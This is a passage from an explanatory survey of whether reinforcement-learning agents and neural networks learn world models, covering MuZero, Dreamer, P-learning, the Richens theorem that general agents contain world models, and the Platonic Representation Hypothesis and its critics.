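This doesn't contradict the Go result, because Schrittwieser and colleagues let the search use both the move probabilities and the value function. A model can support a very long search along sensible lines of play and still be very inaccurate elsewhere. Jinke He and colleagues studied small deterministic tasks, and they warn that their findings may not apply to programs that add other losses to MuZero's.

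None of these tests changed the goal, which would be a harder test of the model. A new goal usually calls for unfamiliar actions, whose results the model predicts least accurately. The planner would also need a new rule for reading rewards off the hidden states, because *g* predicts rewards for the old goal. One could fit this rule to old recordings. But if *h* gives states 1 and 2 the same hidden state, no rule can assign a reward of 10 to one and 0 to the other.

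### Checking the model against what happens next

An obvious remedy is to make training check more of the model's predictions. EfficientZero is a version of MuZero with an added loss, which *Reinforcement Learning* gives in this form:

$$\big(z_{t+1}-g(z_t,a_t)\big)^2$$

Here *z* is the hidden state that the network computes from a real observation. The loss compares the hidden state that *g* predicted with the one the network computes from the observation that followed. EfficientZero therefore has to predict only its own summary of the next observation, not the pixels.

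The Dreamer programs do predict pixels. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV3 learns to predict the reward, whether the episode will continue and the next hidden state. It also has to reconstruct the current image from its hidden state, so that state has to encode everything in the image. Dreamer's policy learns entirely from sequences the model generates.

The three programs would treat the mistaken model from the worked example differently:

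| Program | What training checks | Would it correct "always state 1"? |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value, choice of action | No |
| EfficientZero | The same, and its own next hidden state | Only if it gives states 1 and 2 different hidden states |
| DreamerV3 | Reward, end of episode, next hidden state, image | Yes, if the two states look different |

Both additions improve play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) tested EfficientZero on Atari games after only 100,000 steps of experience, and its results were much poorer in every game tested without the added loss. For DreamerV2, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) found that blocking the image error from influencing the hidden states lowered scores on 51 of 55 games and raised them on 3, while blocking the reward error lowered them on 22 and raised them on 15. The paper suggests that representations that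 aren't specific to past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

MuZero set its Atari record without predicting images, so these results don't show that every program needs to predict them. But MuZero had 20 billion frames of experience. A single image contains far more information than a reward and a value, so it makes sense that predicting observations, or summaries of them, helps most when experience is scarce. He and colleagues propose the same explanation, but as a hypothesis for others to test.

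MuZero's results also measure success at the goal it trained on. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested it in new situations in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They gave MuZero three kinds of added loss, one of which made it reconstruct images. The reconstruction loss needed an extra penalty for the worst pixel, because a model can achieve a low average error by getting the easy parts of a picture right and missing the rest. An image loss can also miss things that matter, such as a ball that decides the game but covers only a few pixels.

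Anand and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on levels they hadn't seen. Adding these losses improved their scores. The losses helped less when a simulated robot arm trained on 45 tasks and was tested on new ones, such as pushing an object instead of picking it up. Unlike a new level, which mostly keeps the old reward, a new task changes it. If missing information had been the only obstacle, the losses should have helped as much on new tasks. The agent's policy and value function were also learned on the old tasks, which may have been the larger problem.

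### Why a designer might want the narrow model

A world model can leave out information deliberately. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation in large problems, and that models that must reconstruct observations use most of their capacity on detail that may not matter.

Suppose the courier can learn only one rule. The pigeon rule would let her predict from the depot which of eight equally likely benches the pigeons will be sitting on, which removes 3 bits of uncertainty per trip. The bridge rule would let her predict whether the bridge will be up, which happens one time in four. This removes about 0.8 bits. She will learn the pigeon rule if she learns by predicting what she'll see, and the bridge rule if she learns by predicting her return.

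Grimm and colleagues made this comparison in their 2020 paper. They collected experience by acting at random in small tasks, such as the grid of four rooms and a game of catching a falling ball. They fitted some models of limited size to make the observed transitions as likely as possible, and others to get a chosen set of values right. They then planned in each model and tested the plan in the real task. When the chosen values were those of randomly generated policies, the value-trained models did better at every size, especially when the models were small. They also prove that fitting the transitions can miss a model of the allowed size that gets the values exactly right.

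A narrow model is often the better choice for an agent with one permanent goal, but it's a bad choice for the user-steered agent that Silver and Sutton proposed in 2025.

### Keeping the goal out, or adding more goals

Recent work tries to keep the efficiency of a learned model without tying it to one reward. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) note that learned models generally depend on their training task. Their model represents part of its hidden state as explicit symbols and predicts reward only from those symbols, while the model as a whole still reconstructs observations. A planner that uses this model can then handle a change of goal, provided the new reward depends on symbols the model already has. The designer therefore still has to choose symbols that cover what the next user will care about.

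*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) separates the goal from the world model more completely. A Dreamer agent explores for an internal reward, and its world model learns from what the agent finds. A separate policy learns the task, but the task reward can't change the world model or the exploration. The task therefore can't narrow the agent's knowledge by influencing which experience it gathers or which errors training corrects.

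A model may also capture a variable that matters to the task and still predict its changes incorrectly, as *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) points out. For example, probing could show that the courier's model records whether the bridge is up without revealing that the model predicts a raised bridge will stay up forever.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, instead keep the agent model-free and train it on more goals. Their method, P-learning, reverses ordinary value learning by holding the agent's values fixed and adjusting a model of the world until it agrees with them. If only one model fits the values, the agent has in effect learned that model, even though it was trained only to predict return.

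The number of goals this takes depends on whether actions have random outcomes. In a finite world without chance, one goal is enough if it gives every state a different value, because the value after an action then identifies where the action led. A simple maze with one exit doesn't qualify, since all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. With chance, a value of 5 might mean a state worth 5 or an even chance of states worth 10 and 0, and the agent needs more goals to tell these apart. Letcher and colleagues prove that having as many goals as states is enough if the goals are independent. They needed far fewer in their experiments, recovering an almost perfect model of a four-room grid from 1 goal when moves were certain, 4 when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

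In a more ambitious goal swap, they trained an agent to move a simulated arm to 4 positions, extracted the model from its values, and trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching chosen speeds of rotation, though the agent had never received a reward for speed. An agent can't predict where the arm will be without knowing how fast it is moving, so the position goals already required the knowledge needed for the speed goals. In another task, driving a car out of a valley, agents with speed goals and agents with position goals contained nearly the same model.

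Letcher and colleagues also found that the better an agent performed, the more accurate its hidden model was, with a rank correlation of 0.98. (Richens, a co-author, had earlier proved a related theorem about agents that can pursue many goals.) But their agents received the true state of the environment as input, whereas MuZero has to learn what to keep from the screen, and P-learning can't recover details that *h* discards.

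## The theorem that general agents contain world models

Letcher and colleagues extracted world models from agents whose values they could read, but an agent's choices alone can be enough. In *General agents need world models* (2025), the conference version of *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent does well enough at a large enough set of goals, anyone who can give it those goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves. The result holds whatever the agent's design or training.

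### What the agent has to be good at

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, at least two actions and no reward. The agent always sees the current state. The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

A goal is something to reach or do now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of such subgoals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, so the robot's goal has a depth of three.

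Richens and colleagues compare the agent with the best possible agent for each goal. An agent has a failure rate *δ* up to depth *n* if, for every goal *ψ* of at most that depth,

$$P(\text{agent achieves }\psi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}P(\pi\text{ achieves }\psi)$$

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to achieve it at least 54% of the time. Goals that no agent could reliably achieve don't count against it.

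### Two doors

The proof works by giving the agent an either-or goal and watching which option it takes. Suppose an observer wants to find out from the courier's behaviour how often the bridge is up. She can leave by the front door, ride to the bridge ten times and find it raised at most *k* times. Or she can leave by the back door, ride there ten times and find it raised more than *k* times. She has no influence over the bridge, so her only real decision is the door, and a good agent takes the door with the better odds. The bridge is up one time in four, which gives these odds:

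| *k* | Front door: raised at most *k* times | Back door: raised more than *k* times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 94% | Back |
| 1 | 24% | 76% | Back |
| 2 | 53% | 47% | Front |
| 3 | 78% | 22% | Front |

The observer increases *k* one step at a time and notes where the courier changes doors. An optimal courier changes at 2, so he estimates the probability as 2/10, or 0.2. With a hundred rides, she would change at 25, and his estimate would be 0.25, which is exactly right.

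A courier with a failure rate of 0.1 may take the worse door if its chance of success is at least nine-tenths of the better door's. In this table that is true only when *k* is 2, where the chances are 47.4% and 52.6%. So she changes doors at 2 or 3, and the observer's estimate is 0.2 or 0.3. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, he gets a complete world model.

Ten rides make a goal of depth 21, with one subgoal for the door and two for each ride (getting to the bridge and finding it up or down). For any depth *n* above 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

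$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate. The bound is loosest for an event with a probability of 0.5:

| Goal depth *n* | Rides | Largest error, *δ* = 0.1 | Largest error, *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

An error of 0.71 rules out nothing, since an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. But *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that the error shrinks with depth even for agents that usually fail, as the last column shows. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 can't choose a door whose chance of success is less than a tenth of the other's. Over 500 rides, one door is almost certain to fail unless *k* is close to the average, so even this agent has to switch doors at roughly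 the right value of *k*.

The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare events. If a ride has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a crash, the allowed error at a depth of 1,001 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.0015, larger than the probability itself. An agent could meet its conditions at that depth and still act as if crashes never happened.

The goals in this proof are also unwieldy, because "at most two out of ten" covers many possible orders of events, each counted as a separate sequence. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, needs only goals that offer two sequences. For example, the observer could ask the courier to choose between finding the bridge raised on her next ride and finding it down on each of the next *s* rides. She would choose four rides in a row with the bridge down (32%) over one with it raised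 (25%), but she wouldn't choose five in a row (24%). These two choices place the probability of finding it raised between 0.245 and 0.276. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the general bound above.

### Goals one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes don't need a world model. Suppose every goal is to reach one of a set of states with the next action. For each set, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, and it can know this without knowing the probabilities.

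The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same chances of leading to each state. Every choice is then optimal, whatever those chances are, so any choices an optimal agent makes are compatible with any value of a given probability between 0 and 1. If the courier always approaches the bridge from the east when she needs to find it down at once, an observer can conclude that the eastern approach is at least as good as the western one, but he can't tell whether the bridge is usually up or almost never up.

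### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and then gave them either-or goals with depths from 10 to 600.

None of the agents met the theorem's condition, because each failed completely at some goals. The procedure still worked, and worked better on more competent agents. Richens and colleagues estimated the greatest goal depth at which each agent kept its average failure rate to a given level. The average error in the extracted probabilities was roughly proportional to one over the square root of that depth, much as in the theorem's bound. Giving the same agent deeper goals reduced the error less. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience,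 the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, because an observer can't extract better knowledge than the agent has.

Whether an average error of 0.031 is small depends on what the average covers. If it covers all 20 next states, 0.031 is only a moderate improvement on estimating every probability as zero, which would give an average error of 0.05 because the probabilities add up to 1. If it covers just the few outcomes that can occur, whose probabilities average at least 0.2, then 0.031 is good. Richens and colleagues describe it as an average over all transitions.

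A bigger limitation is that these agents were designed to learn world models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, and the observer saw only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, even when the agent is far from perfect, but it doesn't test whether an agent without an explicit model would develop one. Letcher and colleagues come closer to testing that, because their agents learned only values.

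### What a single reward can force

An agent that is competent at enough goals therefore passes a kind of goal swap, at least with an observer's help. Once the observer has the transition probabilities, he can plan for any goal that refers to the same states, including goals the agent has never pursued, without new experience. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for an agent with one goal. Value equivalence shows why it couldn't in general, since an agent like MuZero can get the values for its one reward right with a model that predicts the wrong events.

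Silver and colleagues believed that one reward in a rich environment would give an agent a vast variety of subgoals. If they are right, the agent might need a general model after all. But the subgoals in the theorem are set from outside, and the agent has to do well at each of them whether or not doing so brings reward. A pebble collector loses no reward by failing at a subgoal that doesn't lead to pebbles.

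One reward can still reveal a lot if circumstances vary. When the courier is paid for speed, as she was originally, she takes the bridge because it averages 8 minutes and the ring road takes 10. Suppose an observer knows that the bridge route takes 6 minutes when the bridge is down and 14 when it is up. From her choice, the observer can conclude only that the bridge is up at most half the time, since otherwise the ring road would be faster on average. Now suppose traffic on the ring road changes daily, and a board in the depot shows each morning how long that route will take. If she takes the bridge whenever the board shows more than 8 minutes and the ring road whenever it shows less, the observer can calculate that the bridge is up exactly a quarter of the time. Her reward is the same, but the changing traffic gives her a series of either-or choices much like the two doors.

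However, this works only for facts that affect her pay. Her choices wouldn't reveal which bench the pigeons prefer, however much traffic there was. A rich environment with one reward should therefore push an agent towards an accurate model of whatever its reward depends on, and the model would be broader if the reward depended on more of the environment. A pebble collector's reward could depend on a great deal of it if the collector had a company and customers.

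Richens and colleagues make an argument about evolution that supports Silver and colleagues more directly. They suggest that if an animal had to solve simple either-or navigation tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure could kill it, it would need a world model, which could in turn support planning, imagination and social understanding. Special pressures such as living in large groups would then not be needed to explain these abilities. The suggestion is plausible, but it doesn't follow strictly from the theorem, which assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and a dead animal can't.

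### One goal in a changing world

An earlier theorem is closer to the 2021 argument because it keeps the goal fixed and changes the environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if its regret (the gap between its performance and the best possible) stays low across a large set of changes to that environment. A causal model records which things cause which others, not only which tend to occur together. The lower the regret, the closer the agent's model must be to the true one.

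*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition. If an agent keeps getting good results when someone interferes with the things that affect its goal, it must know how those things affect the goal. It must also know what affects those things, and so on back through the chain. The courier with the traffic board is a small example, since her correct responses to changing conditions reveal what her pay depends on. The agent's model must cover everything that affects its goal, directly or indirectly, but it can leave out the rest.

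This theorem is the best formal support for the idea that a single reward could force an agent to acquire broad knowledge. But it applies only to agents that perform well under a large family of changes, and nobody has shown that any natural environment would present such a family, or that a learner would do well under every change in it. An agent may also adapt to a change only after some serious mistakes, in which case it needn't have understood the change beforehand.

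Coping with a changed world takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a red flag flies on the quay whenever the bridge is up. To make any delivery while that holds, the courier needs to know only that the flag and the raised bridge go together. If a boy steals the flag, she has to know that the bridge controls the flag and not the other way round, or she will think the bridge is down and ride towards a gap in the road. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue every goal perfectly in a fixed environment without knowing the direction of such a relationship, because the probabilities of moving from one state to the next are compatible with either direction.

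*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) sets a further limit. If the environment has any randomness, one can guarantee recovering only what would happen if the agent took a given action, not what would have happened on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. For example, a very capable courier need not know whether she would have met a raised bridge last Tuesday if she had taken a different route.

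### Agents that fall short

Real agents are unlikely to have the same low failure rate on every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions deterministically from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which concerns goals up to a fixed depth and lets the agent use its whole history. But it means that, for such an agent, considering ever deeper goals can't improve the theorem's guarantee indefinitely.

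Lu and colleagues respond by judging the agent on one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent has a failure rate below 0.5 on those goals, its choices determine the probability of that transition with an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

This error falls faster with depth than the 2025 bound, but never below the second term. With a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, it stays above 0.031 at any depth, while the 2025 bound reaches 0.024 at a depth of 1,001. Their procedure also compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so it can be used to check an agent in a world we already understand.

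They picture a general agent as a specialist that knows some parts of the world accurately. It may reliably complete a task on a website because it understands the crucial step, such as logging in, and still have a completely wrong model of everything irrelevant to success. This describes the pebble collector better than the theorem's all-round agent does.

Other papers relax different assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* replaces the worst failure rate with an average over a set of diagnostic goals, so an agent can fail completely at a few of them and still qualify. Cifuentes allows agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. If a rate of 0.5 were allowed, an agent could meet the requirement by tossing a coin to choose between the two doors, since it would take the better one half the time, and its behaviour would be the same whatever the bridge did.

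Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent can see the state it is in. Even an agent that sees nothing can reveal how its world works, because the test goals have no deadline. After choosing a door, a blindfolded courier can wander at random and will eventually reach the bridge often enough, though she might fulfil the goal without noticing. Only the choice of door requires knowledge, and to choose well she has to know how likely the bridge is to be up.

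This version of the theorem requires goals to be stated in terms of the true state of the world. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Since most practical agents have incomplete information and limited time, the theorem covers them less well than the general statement suggests.

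### A model that exists and a model in use

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains enough information to calculate the transition probabilities. They say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent plans with a model, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. A courier could know nothing about the bridge but carry an enormous book that lists the right door for every possible goal. The observer could still work out from her answers how often the bridge is up. Whether she has a world model depends partly on how the term is defined. Zhu notes that people use it for many kinds of system, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model.

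The distinction matters for the goal swap because if the observer extracts the probabilities from the book, he can plan for a new kind of goal, but the courier would have nothing to look up. Conversely, an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and its choices would then make it look more ignorant than it is. Probing its internal activations might find knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour.

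The theorem does improve on the more famous good-regulator theorem of 1970, to which *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this line of work. In the 1970 paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem proves much less than this. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible will always respond to the same state in the same way, and Conant and Ashby call this fixed response a model. By that definition, even a device that responds to every state with the same action would count as a model. The 2025 theorem at least requires the agent to contain something that predicts what happens next.

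Richens and colleagues hope that extracting such models will help people check the plans of agents in environments that people don't understand well. The extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, which is when supervision matters most. But the observer has to give the agent a great many goals and trust that it is honestly trying to achieve each one.

### Orthogonal or oblique

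That trust is essential because the theorem takes the goals as known. *Math for AI safety* points out that behaviour alone can't determine both an agent's goal and its model, because many different pairs would produce the same choices. For example, a courier may avoid the towpath because she thinks it floods often or because she hates mud.

This bears on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. AIXI is one reason someone might believe it, since one can replace the total reward in its equation with another utility and keep the predictor. The 2025 theorem also seems to support the thesis. If every sufficiently general agent in an environment contains an accurate model of it, two such agents could want opposite things and agree about how the world works.

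In her essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly in agents with limited resources. Some of what makes up an agent is a mixture of the two, and agents don't tend to divide into a part that holds beliefs, which converges on the truth, and a part that holds values, which could be anything. She rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that pursuing one goal is no harder for an intelligent agent than pursuing another, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself. She also rejects the opposite view, that all agents would come to share the same values as they became more intelligent.

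One of her reasons is that an agent has to state its goals in some set of concepts, and learning can change those concepts. A chemist who wanted above all to collect phlogiston, the substance people once thought escaped from burning things, would have needed a new goal after learning about oxygen, and more than one could have counted as the successor to the old one.

The theorem can't settle this, because it fixes the list of states in advance and defines every goal in terms of that list. An agent in the theorem never discovers that its concepts were wrong. The theorem shows only that one can calculate a model from the agent's responses, not that the agent consists of a model with a place to insert a goal. One could do the same for the courier with the book, who has no separate model.

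For limited agents, the evidence supports Taylor on one point. People in the maze experiments remembered the obstacles that mattered to their plans, and MuZero's model was most accurate for the actions its own policy preferred. When an agent knows only parts of the world, as Lu and colleagues describe, its goals help decide which parts. Performing well across many goals weakens this influence, because an agent that does nearly as well as possible at all of the theorem's goals cannot be far wrong about the probabilities, whatever its own preferences.

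## Whether networks trained on different objectives learn the same things

The theorem about general agents doesn't cover ordinary neural networks, but Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these networks are also converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives on different data. The name refers to Plato, who compared the things we perceive to shadows of an ideal reality. If the hypothesis is right, a large network's objective has little influence on what it learns.

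### Counting shared neighbours

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Two networks can be compared by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. Comparing the lists number by number would be pointless, because each network arranges its numbers in its own way.

For each input, Huh and colleagues find the *k* nearest neighbours in each network and calculate the share that the two networks have in common. The score is the average share over all inputs. The networks can take different kinds of input. If every picture has a caption, one can compare a picture's neighbours in a vision network with its caption's neighbours in a language model.

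Suppose there are five captioned pictures, and *k* is 2:

| Picture and caption | Nearest two by picture | Nearest two by caption | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | van, pigeon | van, loaf | 0.5 |
| Van | bicycle, loaf | bicycle, loaf | 1 |
| Loaf | roll, pigeon | roll, van | 0.5 |
| Roll | loaf, pigeon | loaf, van | 0.5 |
| Pigeon | roll, loaf | loaf, roll | 1 |

The score is 0.7, only 0.2 above chance. Choosing neighbours at random would give 0.5 on average, because each input has only four possible neighbours.

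Huh and colleagues compared networks by the share of ten nearest neighbours they had in common among 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, where random choice would score about 0.01. Scores reached only 0.16, so even well-matched networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Their main evidence is that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of vision networks, although it had learned from text alone.

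"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision networks and found that those that solved more of 19 standard image tasks represented images more similarly. The comparison is better evidence about data than about objectives, because sixty of the networks had learned by contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell inputs that belong together from inputs that don't. Those sixty differed mainly in the images they were trained on.

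### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer work for a thousand tasks than for ten, much as with value-equivalent models. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to find it. Finally, a large network could fit its data in many ways, but networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size.

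The first reason is about how broad the objective is, and a single objective can be broad. For example, predicting the next word of any text on the internet requires some grammar, geography and arithmetic.

Huh and colleagues also derive what contrastive learning should converge to in an idealised world. If *f* is the representation and *a* and *b* are two observations, then

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}+c$$

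The left side is how similar the network makes *a* and *b*, and *c* is a constant. *P*(*a*|*b*) is the probability of meeting *a* close in time to *b*, and *P*(*a*) is the probability of meeting it at all. The logarithm is about 1.4 if pigeons turn up near bread four times as often as they do in general, and 0 if bread makes no difference. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, each picture has the same probabilities as its description, so a network trained on either pictures or descriptions will learn the same similarities.

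Research on colour gives some support to the idea that networks trained on different objectives learn the same things. Huh and colleagues made one map of colours based on how often they appear within four pixels of each other in photographs, and another based on how language models represent colour words. Both maps roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

The derivation applies one kind of objective to different data, so it doesn't show that networks trained on different objectives learn the same things. Real pictures and descriptions also don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it's like to watch a solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They add that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence, and that their argument covers only systems optimised for many tasks. A program that predicts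 protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may learn few of the same things, and a shortcut may work better for either than an accurate representation of the world.

### How far the result depends on the measure

Huh and colleagues first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, and found only a very weak trend. They preferred nearest neighbours partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Later researchers have examined this choice closely.

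*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. On similarity measures such as CKA, even two unrelated networks get a positive score, which grows with the number of values each network uses to represent an input. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

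To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recomputed the best match each time. They counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded about 95% of the shuffled scores. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when they measured similarity with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when they used nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between inputs.

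*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. The researchers joined all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links and compared which links two networks had in common. After the same correction, agreement on the links still generally rose with ability, but the trend flattened as they required the lengths of the links to match more closely. This measure isn't purely global, though, because the set always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it.

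The most damaging re-measurement is in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which enlarged the collection of pictures. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only one other car near it, so the vision network and the language model both choose that car. In a large one, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car. As the collection grew from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the score between vision and language for ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

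When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection's size as the collection grew, the score between pictures and text stayed stable. Ten neighbours among 1,024 is about 1%, so they argue that the agreement Gröger and colleagues called local is agreement on broad categories. They also tested 55 language models and found that the recent ones mostly don't continue the 2024 trend when ability is measured by reasoning and general knowledge. The trend partly continues on two older tests of language ability. However, they used the same vision network throughout, which may have limited the agreement.

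Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, but that explains only part of the gap between language models and vision networks. Lengthening the captions narrowed the gap up to 100 to 250 words, but not beyond that. Language models' agreement with vision networks was then 83–92% of the agreement between two vision networks on a measure dominated by broad differences between pictures, and 51–58% on one that ranks all pairs of pictures by similarity. When Koepke and colleagues ranked only pairs within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77–85%, which fits this account less neatly.

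### One network, three tasks

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, kept the network and the data the same and changed only the task. They created 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained copies of a network from the same starting settings, each to name the shape, the texture or the colour. They then froze each copy and tested whether a simple predictor could identify each of the three features from its upper layers, much as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero.

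The predictor could identify colour perfectly from one layer of an untrained network. It was less accurate on shape and least accurate on texture, but still well above the 14.3% expected from guessing. Training the network to name one feature made that feature easier to identify, unless the predictor already identified it perfectly. Training generally made the other two features harder to identify than before, though the predictor still did better than chance.

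The results were similar for a second network design and for pictures of large letters made up of small ones. But the images were small and artificial, each training set had only a few thousand of them, and each network had a single narrow task.

In some experiments two features each predicted the right answer every time, and the networks mainly used one of them. They preferred colour to shape and shape to texture. In some layers the neglected feature became harder to read than in an untrained network. In another experiment, with strings of ones and zeros, networks relied more on an easy clue that was right 80% of the time than on a difficult one that was right 90% of the time. The objective is therefore only a partial guide to what a network learns, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones also suggests.

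Hermann and Lampinen also measured how similar the networks were overall. Two networks trained on the same task were much more alike than two trained on different tasks, which resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network.

### Newer comparisons

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 25 networks on natural photographs, looking for features that recur across many of them. The networks had the same architecture and training images, but each was trained on a different visual task. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared features, and those trained on two-dimensional properties of the image had the least. The paper concludes that the objective makes only a slight difference.

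*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) also suggests that a network can learn more than its labels seem to require. It trained networks from scratch on the same photographs, sorted into either 1,000 categories or far fewer, and reported that networks trained on very coarse labels learned human-aligned representations. But the main set of coarse labels came from dividing up the representations of an already trained network, so those labels may have passed on some of what that network had learned.

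Another experiment found a much larger effect. *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures* (2026) trained representations on the same psychological data with two objectives. The first rewarded matching teachers' data with children's, and the correct match was among the top ten 56% of the time. The second, which added information about behaviour, separated groups of children by behaviour much better, but the correct match was among the top ten only 4% of the time. Neither representation predicted the children's scores on a behavioural questionnaire better than guessing the average, so neither was useful for every task.

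Comparisons of existing networks are harder to interpret. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 vision networks on 23 image datasets and found that the networks grouped more clearly by objective than by architecture or size. But objective and training data overlapped heavily, because only the networks trained on pictures with text had seen the largest datasets. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes separating the two by keeping the images identical and relabelling them by shape, digit or colour.

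Training networks on the same final objective may not remove the effects of earlier objectives. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained identical networks on two tasks in opposite orders, then gave them the same final training. The networks came to behave alike, but their representations still differed at the end of the experiment.

### Broad categories and lost details

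The evidence that networks converge is largely compatible with the evidence that objectives matter. Most of the networks Huh and colleagues studied had broad objectives, such as matching varied images or predicting text, while Hermann and Lampinen's had to name one of seven colours, shapes or textures. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that networks trained to match pictures with captions had representations especially similar to those of language models, but the similarity fell after further training to classify images.

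Two networks can also get a high similarity score when one of them has lost a feature that the other represents. For example, both might separate vehicles from birds, although only one can distinguish a bicycle with a flat tyre. Hermann and Lampinen trained one network to report both an easy feature and a difficult one, and its representation closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. A later paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), found a similar bias toward easy features even in networks that had learned every feature. According to *Representation biases* (2025), teaching the difficult feature first narrows the gap between the two features.

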